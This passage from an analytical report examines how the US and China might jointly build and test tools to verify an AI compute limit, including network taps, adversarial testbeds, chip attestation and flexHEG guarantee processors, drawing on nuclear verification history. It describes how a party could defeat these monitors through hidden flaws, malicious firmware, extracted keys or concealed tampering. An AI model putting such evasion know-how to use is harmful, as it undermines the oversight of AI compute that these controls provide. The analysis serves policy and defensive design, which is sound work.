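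Under an agreement between the United States and China, each government would be both attacker and defender, whereas advice of this kind generally assumes that these are different people. If China found a flaw in a tap both countries used and said nothing, it would gain a way to cheat, but American companies could exploit the same flaw without Chinese inspectors noticing. A government has good reason to report flaws if it mainly wants the limit to hold, but not if it expects to cheat. Even an honest government might hesitate to report a very obscure flaw, because doing so may reveal how skilled its intelligence agencies are.

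The two sides could agree to log every flaw on the day they find it and to stop relying on the affected tool until someone has fixed it. This would work for attacks in a shared laboratory, where both teams see the result. But neither side could enforce the agreement for flaws the other found at home.

### Finding the flaws first

The main reply to the fear of backdoors is to let many more people look for them, through the open-source development and bug bounties that Bucknall and colleagues suggest. A state that has planted a backdoor, or is saving a flaw for later, won't report it for a bounty, but it runs the risk that someone else, such as a graduate student, will find the same weakness and claim the money. Participants at *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an event on AI verification organised by the nonprofits FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, thought open designs could also reassure a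 host that a sensor cannot send out more information than the parties intended.

An open design helps only if the factory followed it. Baker and colleagues call for openly vetted designs for the security features in chips, but they list checking a finished chip's scan against its published design as an unsolved problem. Cankaya is more pessimistic, and notes that researchers have altered chips during manufacture in ways that are nearly impossible to detect, even with an electron microscope. Cankaya also quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system". Bounties are therefore much better at finding mistakes and backdoors in software than at finding deliberate changes to hardware.

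Lucid Computing, the startup whose testbed came up earlier, is trying to make attacks on verification tools routine. *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes how Lucid installs its equipment in a cluster that a government-funded research institute runs for ordinary domestic work. Lucid builds and repairs the equipment. The institute directs the attacks and writes the test plan, which Lucid doesn't see in advance. The publication rules are set before testing starts and require negative results to be published along with the rest.

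The first version has two servers with eight H100s each. It tests claims about where the chips are, what work they did and which model they loaded. Lucid has given itself 18 months to estimate computation from power use to within 10%, detect when someone moves a chip without permission, and repair every serious vulnerability that the testers find. Lucid's *AI Infrastructure Field Guide* also offers free access to a site in Sunnyvale, California, to qualified researchers who commit to publishing their findings. That site has only one cabinet so far, and AI chips are not guaranteed.

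Lucid says the European project is "not a treaty-grade verification stack". Scaling from two servers to a hundred thousand chips remains unsolved, and the project can't verify anything about undeclared chips. The power target is also loose by the standards of a treaty. With a 10% error, a site with 10,000 chips could hide the work of 1,000 if the verifier had no other check. Still, there is little else of this kind. Lucid cites a review by the engineering firm Amodo that rated adversarial testing among the least developed parts of the field. The review also found that nobody had started attacking recomputation, which checks the results of declared work by rerunning it.

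A joint project could also separate builders from attackers, with a Chinese institute attacking American equipment and an American one attacking Chinese equipment. But Lucid's testers have no obvious reason to hide their best attack, and a rival's testers might have one. Suppose a Chinese state laboratory found five weaknesses in an American tap and reported four. Those four reports would be useful whatever the laboratory's motives, because American engineers could repeat each attack and fix the cause. But the engineers could conclude very little from the lack of further reports. A joint project would therefore do well to include a neutral team too, and to trust that team more than a rival's when it reports finding nothing.

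### Independent layers and separate copies

Another reply is that if the partner defeats one tool, others may still catch the violation, such as the remaining layers in Baker and colleagues' scheme. If three independent layers each had a 50% chance of detecting a violation, together they would have an 87.5% chance. Participants at the AViD workshop similarly thought that layered defences could make secret cheating harder, but they doubted that attestations from hardware inside an adversary's data centre would be enough on their own against a state.

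Joint development makes the layers of verification less independent. A partner that helped design the tap, the power meter and the chip's security features would know the weaknesses of all three, and could look for a violation that none of them would catch. Interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies are the best protection against such a partner because they are outside the project.

Even so, national intelligence can't fill every gap. Harack and colleagues think it is of limited use for checking rules about computation, since states can't reliably learn in detail what another state's computers are doing. It can help find a large hidden data centre, but it is less likely to show that a state has understated the size of a training run at a known one. Johnston's maxims also include the warning that "we have many layers of security" is the second most common excuse for not fixing a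 vulnerability.

Separately built copies offer some protection against both backdoors and shared mistakes. Cankaya proposes that several simple devices, with parts from different suppliers and without too much shared code or architecture, should process the same traffic and compare their answers. Suppose each of two devices has a 10% chance of containing a flaw that the cheater can exploit. If the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both devices have one is 1%. If both devices were built from the same circuit design, the chance could be close to 10%.

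Cankaya would have each side use processors that it trusts itself, instead of seeking complex chips that both rivals trust. Both would have to trust only simple optical parts, which either could send to a laboratory for inspection. If an American tap sent fingerprints out of a Chinese data centre, the Chinese operator would receive an identical copy of the signal. The operator could calculate the fingerprints itself and confirm that the tap had sent nothing else. This would make a backdoor in the tap much harder to use for spying.

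This counts against the fullest form of joint development, in which both countries use one common device. The two teams can publish their designs and attack each other's prototypes, but their devices should differ in design. They would still have to agree on exactly what output each device should give, because otherwise they couldn't tell a violation from a difference in engineering.

### Where the objection still stands

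The objection is strongest for security features inside commercial AI chips. A flaw in a purpose-built network tap is useful for little except cheating on the agreement, but companies already use the protected computing features of ordinary processors to keep models and customer data confidential. According to the AViD workshop's summary, these features typically give limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks. If an American and a Chinese team found a new attack on them, both countries' intelligence agencies could use it long before anyone had replaced the chips. Governments therefore have good reason to keep testing of these features out of a joint laboratory, at least until the manufacturer can fix what the testers find.

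False alarms are a problem for every kind of tool. A mismatch in the records might come from cheating, faulty software or a random hardware error, and Cankaya points out that the mismatch alone doesn't show which. The parties have to test the system to learn what its ordinary errors look like, or mistaken accusations could end the agreement. But a partner in those tests would also learn which anomalies the verifier usually excuses. Random sampling doesn't solve this, because the verifier may examine the right segment and dismiss what it sees. Cankaya wants the parties to agree in advance on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations, ending in a finding of either technical error or malice, but nobody has yet shown that two rival governments would accept such a process.

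Joint development also gives a cheater more time to prepare. A state involved since the first prototype might have several years to practice evading the tool, while a state that first saw it during installation might have months. Cankaya's system partly offsets this by letting the verifier recheck old records with newer software, so a cheater has to defeat methods that don't exist yet. That deters a state that worries about being exposed years later, but it does less to stop one that expects to gain a decisive advantage before then. An audit in 2032 might prove that a state broke the ceiling in 2029, but the state would already have been using the model for three years.

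## What rivals learned from joint nuclear verification

American weapons scientists have worked on verification with Soviet, Russian and Chinese counterparts since the 1980s. One project tested a measurement that both governments then wrote into a treaty. Another produced prototypes but no agreement, and a third broke up over spying allegations. These projects are the best available evidence on whether joint work builds trust or reveals too much, though the cases are few and the participants wrote much of the history.

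### Two explosions in 1988

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 prohibited the United States and the Soviet Union from testing nuclear weapons of more than 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Neither side ratified it for sixteen years, largely because they disagreed about how to measure underground explosions on each other's territory.

Seismologists can estimate a yield from thousands of kilometres away. They measure the magnitude m of the seismic waves and work backwards to the yield Y in kilotons, using a formula of the form

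m = a + b log₁₀ Y

The difficulty is that a depends on the geology of the test site. The ground beneath the Soviet site near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, carries seismic waves better than the ground beneath Nevada, so the same bomb produces a stronger signal there. Suppose b is 0.75 and an American analyst, relying on experience in Nevada, sets a too low by 0.2. A Soviet test of exactly 150 kilotons would then look like one of about 280 kilotons, and the Soviet Union would appear to have broken the treaty.

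The Reagan administration, unlike earlier American governments, did not consider seismic estimates of a test's yield good enough. From 1983 it pushed for a hydrodynamic method, which measures the shock wave close to the bomb. In the American version, called CORRTEX, technicians lower a cable into a hole near the device. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, electrical pulses track how fast it shortens, and technicians calculate the yield from that speed. This avoids the uncertainty about how waves travel from Kazakhstan to a distant seismometer, but it requires foreign technicians to work beside a nuclear device whose design the host wants to keep secret.

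According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, an online history with participants' recollections, senior weapons scientists from both countries met in Geneva in 1987 to help the diplomats settle the dispute. The two sides decided to try the methods on real explosions, and their foreign ministers signed an agreement for the tests in May 1988. The United States set off a test called Kearsarge in Nevada on 17 August, and the Soviet Union set off one at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. Teams from both countries measured both yields on site. According to an American statement from the day of the first test (Reagan Library, 1988), the two sides were then to discuss the results.

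The readings let each side compare the other's measurements with its own. They also gave seismologists an explosion at each site with a yield measured on the spot, which they needed to calibrate their seismic estimates. According to one technical estimate from the period, seismic methods could come within a factor of 1.3 of the true yield once scientists had calibrated the Soviet site. A seismic estimate of 150 kilotons would then mean a true yield between about 115 and 195 kilotons.

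On the day of the Soviet explosion, the US government declared that the experiments had shown CORRTEX to be effective and non-intrusive, and that the Soviet Union should now be able to accept its routine use (Reagan Library, 1988). Nobody can have done much analysis of that day's data by then. The Americans had chosen CORRTEX five years earlier, and they wanted the experiment to persuade the Soviets to accept it.

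They got part of what they wanted in the protocol that the two presidents signed in June 1990, which allowed both seismic and hydrodynamic measurements of tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons. The treaty came into force that December, which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits to the success of the experiments. The Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test in October, so American teams never used the protocol on a Soviet explosion.

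The people involved thought the experiment had created trust. Evgeny Avrorin, scientific director of one of the Soviet weapons laboratories, recalled that "both sides developed a level of trust in each other" by working step by step. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet team in Nevada, thought personal contact with American physicists mattered more than any monitoring procedure. But relations had already begun to improve under Mikhail Gorbachev, which made the experiment possible and might have led to a protocol even without the experiment. The experiment probably made agreement easier, but a single case can't show by how much.

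The joint tests also provide little evidence about sharing a device, because the teams didn't build the instruments together and each could base its conclusions on its own. Watching CORRTEX at work gave the Soviet Union little ability to cheat, because seismometers in other countries would still have recorded any large explosion.

### Twenty years of trial networks

A ban on all nuclear tests required a way to detect a small explosion anywhere in the world and tell it apart from an earthquake. In 1976, at Sweden's suggestion, the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts, most of them seismologists, to study the problem. Governments still disagreed about whether anyone could verify such a ban.

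The group ran three trials, each more ambitious than the last. Console recounts in *The GSE Story* that in the first, in 1984, stations exchanged mainly parameters, such as the arrival time and strength of a wave. A progress report to the Conference on Disarmament (1988) describes plans for a second trial, in which stations would also share full recordings for international centres to process. The third trial began full-scale operation on 1 January 1995, while diplomats were negotiating the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. That treaty's monitoring system also detects sound in the air and the oceans and samples for radioactivity, but Ringdal (1996) judged seismic monitoring to be the most developed of the four technologies, largely because of the group's work.

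Seismic data became easier to trust when countries received full recordings instead of only a station's figures, because they could repeat the analysis rather than rely on the station's own reading of the signal. An AI verifier would likewise prefer a data centre's logs to its declared total, but the logs might contain many secrets, while a seismic recording contains few.

The group also did useful work when relations were bad. When its chairman, Ola Dahlman, sent its third report to the Conference on Disarmament (1984), he noted that the experts had adopted it unanimously. The Soviet Union had walked out of talks with the United States on nuclear missiles a few months earlier, so the thaw can't explain that agreement. It probably helped that the experts were studying signals everyone's instruments could receive and that states kept control of their own stations.

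Dahlman (2013), in *How Can Science Support a Process Towards a World Free of Nuclear Weapons?*, stresses that the scientific work began long before negotiations. This is the best precedent for building AI verification tools before anyone has agreed on a treaty, but it also shows that tools alone are not enough. By the late 1960s seismologists could already monitor tests as well as the United States had asked in 1963, yet the comprehensive ban did not open for signature until 1996, and the United States has still not ratified it.

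### Checking a warhead without seeing it

A treaty that limited warheads would need inspectors to confirm that the object in a sealed container was a warhead. Measuring its radiation can confirm this, but detailed measurements can also help an expert work out the warhead's secret design. In 1989, for example, Soviet officials let American scientists hold a gamma-ray detector over a missile launcher on the cruiser *Slava* in the Black Sea, and the readings identified uranium and plutonium in the warhead inside.

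An information barrier is meant to let the inspector have the answer without the measurement. A typical check goes like this:

1. The host declares what is in the container, for example a warhead containing weapons-grade plutonium.
2. The two sides agree on criteria, such as a minimum mass of plutonium and a maximum share of the isotope plutonium-240, which is scarcer in weapons-grade material.
3. A detector beside the container records the radiation and passes the data to a processor inside a shielded box.
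4. The processor compares the data with the criteria.
5. A green light shows that the object passed, or a red light that it failed.
6. The operators cut the power, and the processor keeps no record of the data.

The host worries that the box will leak secret measurements. Its designer might have made the light flicker in a pattern that encodes them, or hidden some memory that survives the power cut. The inspector worries about a false result, since someone on the host's side could turn the light green with a concealed switch. With other monitoring equipment, an inspector who doubts a result can check the raw data, but here the inspector isn't allowed to see the raw data. Both sides therefore have to be satisfied with the electronics before the measurement starts. The UK government says in its outline of this work that both parties need "full trust and confidence" in the barrier for the verification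 system to succeed.

Joint design is one way to provide that confidence. Another is to build several identical boxes and let the inspector pick one for the measurement and another to take home and dismantle. The inspector has to choose both before the measurement, because the host is unlikely to release a box that has been next to a warhead. By choosing at random, the inspector can catch a host that has tampered with only some of the boxes, but if every box contains the same backdoor, the inspector has to find it in the laboratory.

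From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked together on the Trilateral Initiative, a project to let the agency inspect plutonium from dismantled weapons. The two countries were considering placing this plutonium under inspection, but the agency's usual precise measurements would have exposed classified information. The partners therefore developed an information barrier that reported only whether the material had the agreed properties. They made technical progress, but the two governments never agreed to use the system, and the initiative ended without either country placing any weapons material under it.

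In 2005, the United Kingdom offered to work with other countries on verifying the dismantlement of warheads, and in 2007 it began research with Norway, according to a UK government presentation (2012). Hoibraten (2011) calls it the first collaboration of its kind between a state with nuclear weapons and a state without them. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the UK to help Norway acquire a bomb, or Norway to seek such help, so the Norwegians could not simply study a British warhead.

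The partners therefore replaced plutonium with cobalt-60, a radioactive metal that has nothing to do with weapon design. They also rehearsed "managed access", the rules and physical screens that let inspectors into a secret site without showing them its secrets. In exercises in 2008 and 2009, Norway played Torland, a fictional country dismantling an imaginary "Odin class" weapon, and the British played inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons (UK government, 2012). In a paper for a treaty conference at the United Nations (2010), the two governments described the collaboration as a process of building trust.

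However, the UK and Norway were NATO allies that already trusted each other a good deal. Their engineers could argue about a circuit board without wondering whether the other side was preparing to cheat, but American and Chinese engineers could not. Cobalt-60 is also much easier to recognise than plutonium, because nearly all its gamma rays have one of two energies. Sweden and the United States later joined the UK and Norway in a wider partnership, but no arms control treaty has yet used an information barrier to confirm a warhead.

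A joint AI project could make better use of stand-ins. American and Chinese engineers could test a network tap or a power meter while training a published model on public data with ordinary chips. The traffic and power use would closely resemble those of a commercial training run of the same kind, and neither side would expose a model worth stealing.

### The laboratory exchanges with China

*A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) is a first-hand account of the closest precedent for an American and Chinese project. Siegfried Hecker directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory from 1986 to 1997 and helped start the exchanges it describes, so the account is well informed but not neutral.

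Chinese scientists began visiting Los Alamos in 1978, and American weapons scientists later toured sites that China had never shown to Westerners. In 1994 the US government approved a formal programme between the two countries' nuclear laboratories. Hecker wanted it to begin with basic science and move on to weapons safety, but the State Department restricted it to nonproliferation and the protection of nuclear materials. Officials from six agencies supervised the contacts. The agreed aims included "joint development and deployment" of arms control technology, and verification was one of the topics. Workshops began in 1996 and joint projects in 1997. The largest result was a week-long demonstration in Beijing in June 1998 of a system for guarding and accounting for nuclear material.

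China and the United States both learned things outside the official agenda. When a party from Los Alamos visited the Lop Nur test site in 1990, three of its five members worked in intelligence analysis, and Hecker thinks the Chinese knew it. According to an article published by AFSA, the American diplomats' association, what American visitors learned about the geology and depth of China's test tunnels later helped the United States estimate the yields of Chinese weapons more precisely. Hecker believes the Chinese visitors mainly wanted to see how American laboratories organised research, and that China's weapons laboratory later copied much of the American system. This suggests that the most valuable thing a partner learns may be a way of working, which is hard to classify as secret and which a security official looking for stolen blueprints would miss.

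The programme ended because of a scandal that was mostly unrelated to it. In 1995 a Chinese informant walked into a CIA office in Taiwan with evidence that China had detailed information about the W88, an American submarine-launched warhead. In 1998 a US House committee chaired by Christopher Cox began investigating American satellite companies, and that October it extended its inquiry to the weapons laboratories. It concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American warheads. In March 1999 the *New York Times* reported a breach at Los Alamos, and the government announced the dismissal of Wen Ho Lee, a scientist there. Prosecutors never charged Lee with espionage, and he eventually pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information. China broke off contact with the American laboratories.

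An official panel led by Admiral David Jeremiah found that China had obtained classified weapons information through espionage, and that this had probably sped up some of its work. The panel thought China had more likely used the information in its own designs than copied American warheads. It also urged the government to assess the laboratory contacts separately, since they might be valuable for safety and nonproliferation. Hecker says the government ignored that advice.

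Hecker reports no proof, then or since, that the spying took place at Los Alamos. The informant appeared in 1995 and the first workshop took place in 1996, so the formal programme is unlikely to have been the source, but the dates don't rule out the informal visits that had gone on since 1978. *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program*, a defence of the programme, maintains that elaborate controls were in place from the start. In *The Cox Committee Report*, a Stanford group (Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, 1999) also criticised the committee's work, and Hecker quotes their finding that some of the committee's important facts were wrong.

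Public evidence does not show that joint verification work leaked weapon designs, as some had feared, but the suspicion was enough to end the work. A joint AI laboratory would be just as vulnerable to suspicion. If someone stole model weights from an American company, Congress might well shut the laboratory down before anyone had established whether its staff were involved.

The relationship was very hard to repair. In 2004 a senior Chinese scientist told Hecker that contacts between the weapons laboratories could resume if the US Department of Energy stated in writing that past cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Linton Brooks, who ran the American weapons complex, could get agreement within the Bush administration on "legal" but not on "beneficial", and the letter never came. Cooperation with China's civilian nuclear institute recovered, and before the 2008 Beijing Olympics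 the two countries improved security at 11 facilities holding radioactive material. China's weapons laboratory mostly stayed out, but its exchanges with Russian laboratories, which had begun in 1992, were still going on in 2020. Ending the American programme deprived the United States of one of its few views of Chinese weapons scientists' work without isolating those scientists.

### What the United States shared about permissive action links

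People often cite permissive action links as proof that rivals can share sensitive safety technology. Bucknall and colleagues, for example, point to American help to the Soviet Union, but later cases ended in refusal.

In the early 1980s Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, visited Lop Nur and brought back a Chinese request for help with the technology. According to Hecker, the Department of Energy refused, saying the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. That reading was doubtful, because the treaty bans assistance in order to prevent new nuclear powers from emerging, and China had already tested a bomb in 1964. Agnew thought the refusal was very short-sighted. By 1994 Hecker and colleagues at Los Alamos suspected that China might have got help from Russia instead.

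Pakistan fared no better after the attacks of September 2001. Arms Control Wonk's *No PALs For Paks* (2007) quotes a *New York Times* report that the Bush administration considered sharing the links with Pakistan and decided it could not. The same report mentions earlier American help to France and Russia "on delicate points of nuclear security", a phrase that could cover anything from general advice to working designs.

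Permissive action links are a weak precedent for joint verification, even if the Soviet story is accurate, because a state installs them to control its own weapons and doesn't need to show a rival that they work. The two American refusals to share them are more instructive. Officials withheld a device that would have made an accidental or unauthorised explosion less likely, so they might be at least as cautious about sharing security features in advanced chips.

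### How AI differs

Seismometers on other continents can detect an underground nuclear explosion, so both sides in 1988 already had a check that no host could switch off. On-site measurements only had to make it more accurate. A large data centre is visible from orbit, but an observer can't tell from its heat and power supply whether it is training a model or running one. The tools that could tell the difference have to be inside the prover's building, where the prover has the most opportunity to interfere with them. This makes AI verification more like checking a warhead than measuring an explosion, and nuclear rivals made much less progress with warheads.

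Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so a detector that could identify it in 1996 still can. AI hardware and software, however, change every year. A new training method can alter the traffic pattern a network tap was built to detect, and an operator can install new software the day after an inspection. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty took sixteen years from signing to entry into force, and the seismologists' group worked for twenty, but two governments that approved a monitoring device for AI in 2027 might have to examine it again in 2028. They would need a permanent team with the authority to approve changes quickly, which neither the 1988 experiment nor the exchanges with China provided.

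Secrets in AI also have different owners. In 1988 two governments opened test sites that they controlled, and each could decide how much to show. Companies own most of the advanced AI models and the methods behind them, and they have competitors at home as well as abroad. OpenAI might object to a joint project that included Chinese engineers, and might object just as strongly to one that included engineers from Anthropic.

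Companies may also have more to fear from the law. Loral and Hughes, the satellite makers whose dealings with China prompted the Cox investigation, had used Chinese rockets to launch civilian satellites. The US government charged both with breaking its arms export rules. Loral settled for $14 million, and Hughes paid $32 million. Before helping Chinese colleagues work out why a monitoring device had failed, an American chip engineer would want to know whether that help counted as an export.

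## Attestation built into AI chips

Many AI chips can already produce an attestation, which is a signed statement about the software they have loaded. If the statement also covered the work a chip had done, a verifier could check compliance with a limit on training with little other access to the data centre. Baker and colleagues think this method could eventually have the smallest margins of error, because devices outside a chip have to infer its activity from network traffic or electricity use. But the statement is only as reliable as the chip, and an American verifier might be checking a chip that a Chinese company designed, or the reverse.

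### How attestation works

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The private key produces signatures and has to stay secret, while anyone can use the matching public key to check them. In simplified form, attestation by an AI chip goes like this:

1. During manufacture, the chip receives a private key that nobody should be able to read out. The maker issues a certificate, signed with its own key, stating that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip.
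2. When the chip starts, a small program fixed in the hardware checks that the maker has approved the firmware, the low-level software that controls the chip. The program also calculates a short digital fingerprint of the firmware, called a measurement.
3. The verifier sends the chip a random number.
4. The chip signs a report containing the measurement and the random number. An old report would contain a different number, so the prover can't reuse one.
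5. The verifier checks the report with the chip's public key and the certificate with the maker's public key. It then compares the measurement with the one that approved firmware should give.

The private key and the component that protects it form the chip's root of trust, which every later attestation depends on. Anyone who extracts the key can sign a convincing false report about where the chip is and what it is running. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes key extraction as the main security issue for chips that report their own location.

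The verifier also needs a reliable source for the expected measurement, which normally comes from the maker. Baker and colleagues suggest that the prover and the verifier could produce it together by simulating a correct start-up. They note that firmware helps measure itself, so malicious firmware might report the fingerprint of the approved version. To rule that out, inspectors may have to use a microscope to examine the memory that holds the first piece of firmware.

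### What current chips attest

Nvidia offers attestation as part of confidential computing, a feature that stops cloud operators from reading the data of customers who rent their machines. On Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the customer checks two reports together, one on the software environment of the main processor and one from the AI chip. The AI chip releases its encryption keys for the session only after the checks succeed, and the system then protects data in memory and on the links between AI chips. The older H100 left its memory and its direct links to other chips unprotected, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025). That is a serious gap for verifying training, in which thousands of chips constantly exchange data.

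Confidential computing can already help two organisations that want to keep secrets from each other. The UK AI Security Institute used it to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. But both sides presumably trusted the companies that made the chips, and the United States and China could not both do that.

These reports cover the software a machine loaded when it started. A treaty verifier would also want to know what the machine did over the following months. Baker and colleagues propose "workload certificates" to record this. The prover would declare whether a job was training or inference and where in memory the model and data were. Trusted system software would check the declaration and sign a certificate linking the finished model to the code and data that produced it. Two startups, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, have been working on similar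 records for commercial use (Petrie and Aarne, 2025, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*).

A prover could still hide a forbidden run by withholding its certificate, so the chip might keep a protected count of the certificates it has issued. If the count were 500 and the prover handed over 497, the verifier would ask about the other three. Alternatively, the verifier could add up the computing time recorded on the certificates and compare it with the time the chips were available.

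A treaty might also restrict what chips can do. One proposal would make a chip slow down or stop unless it regularly received a fresh licence, which the verifier would issue only after seeing the chip's certificates. This would affect hidden data centres too, because their chips' licences would expire. The scheme would also let whoever issued the licences switch off a rival's computers.

### A second processor in a sealed case

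Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, would move the checks to a separate, simpler processor. The idea comes from the researcher David "davidad" Dalrymple, and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned a three-part report on it. The first part, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), describes a "guarantee processor" that sits between the AI chip and the rest of the data centre and can read everything going in and out of the chip. A protective case encloses the chip and the processor.

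The guarantee processor would check compliance with the rules locally and release only the result, for example that a training run used fewer than 10²⁵ operations. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) explains that states might reject chips that had to "call home" with details of their work.

No single chip performs a large training run, so the chips have to combine their operation counts. In Petrie and Aarne's design, each chip keeps a log with a separate entry for every contributing chip's operations, and sends the log along with any data it passes on. The separate entries prevent double counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each chip kept only a running total, A would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, although the two chips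 had performed only 3,000 operations. With separate entries, A can identify 2,000 of B's 3,000 as its own. Even with a million chips, the log would take up only about 30 megabytes.

The case can be tamper-evident or tamper-responsive. A tamper-evident case leaves a trace when someone opens it, and inspectors look for the trace later. Seals and security cameras can provide this evidence, and international inspectors already use them to monitor nuclear material. A tamper-responsive case has sensors that detect a break-in and immediately trigger a mechanism that wipes the private key or permanently disables the chip.

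Tamper-evident cases are enough for an agreement that only verifies past work, because a state that wants to cheat in secret must avoid leaving traces. If an agreement restricts future work, the cases must be tamper-responsive, since otherwise a state that had decided to leave the agreement could break open its chips and use them freely. Either kind of case has to let out the chip's heat, up to 1,200 watts for some models, and allow for repairs. If one case encloses many chips, technicians will have to open it more often, which gives a cheater more chances to pass off tampering as maintenance.

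### Who holds the keys

In the last step of attestation, the verifier relies on the chip maker's signature. Nvidia is subject to American law, and Huawei, which has built or announced its own confidential computing, is subject to Chinese law. Beijing could order Huawei to certify altered chips or sign firmware that gives false reports, and the signatures would still pass the verifier's checks. Washington could do the same with Nvidia. Attestation that satisfies a bank renting a cloud server therefore proves little to a rival government, unless the maker gives up some control.

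The power to certify chips is one that should be limited. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party monitoring production should publish its own list of the chips' public keys, so that outsiders can compare the lists. If a key appeared on the Chinese list but not the American one, inspectors would know which chip to examine. But the lists can't show whether anyone kept a copy of a private key, so both sides would also need to examine how the chips generate their keys.

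The other is the power to approve firmware. Baker and colleagues think the parties would have to revoke the designer's signing key, and could then give its authority to others. If this applied to the AI chip's firmware, Nvidia might need two governments' permission to fix a bug in a commercial product. With flexHEG, the governments could leave most of the AI chip's firmware to Nvidia and control only the guarantee processor's firmware. Petrie and Aarne propose that the processor accept an update only if at least *k* of *n* named parties have signed it.

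| Signatures required | Main danger |
|---|---|
| Either government alone | One side could rewrite the rules in its own favour |
| Both governments | One side could block a repair to a flaw that it was secretly using |
| Any two of the United States, China and a neutral body | The neutral body and one government could overrule the other |

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, take the second danger seriously. A state that found a way around the rules and then withheld its signature might become the only one not bound by them. The danger is smaller if the chips only report on their work and don't restrict it. The two sides could then install updates voluntarily, since each attestation would show which version produced it, and a verifier could stop accepting reports from a version it no longer trusted. For this reason, a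 first agreement would do well not to have the chips enforce its rules.

### Checking the silicon against the design

After both governments accept a design, they still have to establish that the chips in use follow it. Baker and colleagues describe how laboratories might do this. Technicians would strip a chip layer by layer and photograph each layer through an electron microscope. They would compare the pictures with the layout, which is the drawing the factory works from, and then compare the layout with the circuit design behind it. Someone would also have to search the design for backdoors. An advanced chip can have up to 100 layers, but a laboratory can save time by stripping several copies at once or by examining only the security component.

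This destroys the chip, so inspectors can examine only a sample. They may also miss an alteration, because some circuit elements with different functions look alike under the microscope, particularly in chips with smaller features. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) recommends that designers avoid these look-alike elements.

Aarne and Petrie suggest testing about one finished device in a thousand. If a factory had slipped in *n* altered devices, the chance that the sample contained at least one would be

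1 − 0.999ⁿ

If 1,000 devices had been altered, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one. As shown earlier, a cheater would need about 80,000 H100s to reach 10²⁷ operations within a year, and the sample would almost certainly include one of them. But 100 chips could reach 10²⁴ operations in under ten months, and the chance of sampling one of those is less than 10%. Random inspection therefore works much better for enforcing a high compute ceiling than a low one. These figures assume that inspectors recognise any altered chip they sample, but Aarne and Petrie would image only some of the sample to save money.

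Governments could afford to test a sample of chips to destruction. At $30,000 a chip, destroying one in every thousand of four million H100s would use up $120 million of hardware, and the laboratory work would add to the cost. A separate guarantee processor would be much cheaper to sample, because inspectors could take it before assembly without touching the AI chip. They would also see much less of Nvidia's proprietary design.

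Engineers could also build the guarantee processor from field-programmable gate arrays, chips whose circuits can be configured after manufacture. Petrie and Aarne think these might be easier to inspect because their structure is more uniform. Someone planning a backdoor at the factory would also find it hard to predict what each part of the chip would later do.

Open designs make inspection possible, and projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra already publish designs for security hardware. Governments could easily increase these projects' limited resources. But a published design may contain a weakness that looks like an ordinary engineering choice. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two published American encryption standards. They think such a trick would be harder in a joint project, where each side has to justify its choices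 to the other.

If the two sides can't work that closely, each could add its own guarantee processor. Both processors would check the same work, and the device would lock if their answers differed, so a backdoor in one would not be enough to cheat. Aarne and Petrie guess that this might raise the overhead from 5% to 10% of the cost of the AI chip. A third country could also trust the result, unless it thought the two blocs were colluding.

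Duplication would let either side sabotage the other's data centres by making its own processor give wrong answers. A third processor and a majority vote would prevent that, but someone would have to supply the third processor. Both sides would also have to trust the case and the mechanism inside it that compares the answers. Aarne and Petrie suggest placing one case inside another, with a different bloc making each, or having each bloc make the cases for the other's chips. Having each bloc make the other's guarantee processors would not work, because the maker might use a hidden flaw to restrict its rival's chips.

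### Development time and known weaknesses

Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version of flexHEG in under two years and then add it to existing chips. Petrie and Aarne are somewhat more cautious, allowing one to three years for a tamper-evident case and two to four years for a complete system if it turns out to be easy to fit into modern data centres. If chip makers have to build the hardware in, changing their designs might take one to four years. It would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop being useful for the most advanced models, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. Harack and colleagues expect that five years of serious effort would make rules on data-centre computation verifiable through a combination of methods.

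Petrie and Aarne describe a programme costing between $10 million and $100 million, which is small beside the price of the chips. Baker and colleagues report that grants for flexHEG research totalled $4.1 million in 2024. Petrie and colleagues suggest that AI systems could shorten the schedule by writing and checking the verification software. They would do less to speed up factories or the replacement of old chips.

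The security record of existing hardware is mixed. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential-computing and root-of-trust technologies. But Apple has made the start-up checks on iPhones much harder to defeat than they were a decade ago. Nvidia publishes only part of its system, so *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) had to reconstruct much of how it works before analysing its security. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, Nvidia did not claim that its confidential computing could withstand sophisticated physical tampering, which a treaty verifier has to expect.

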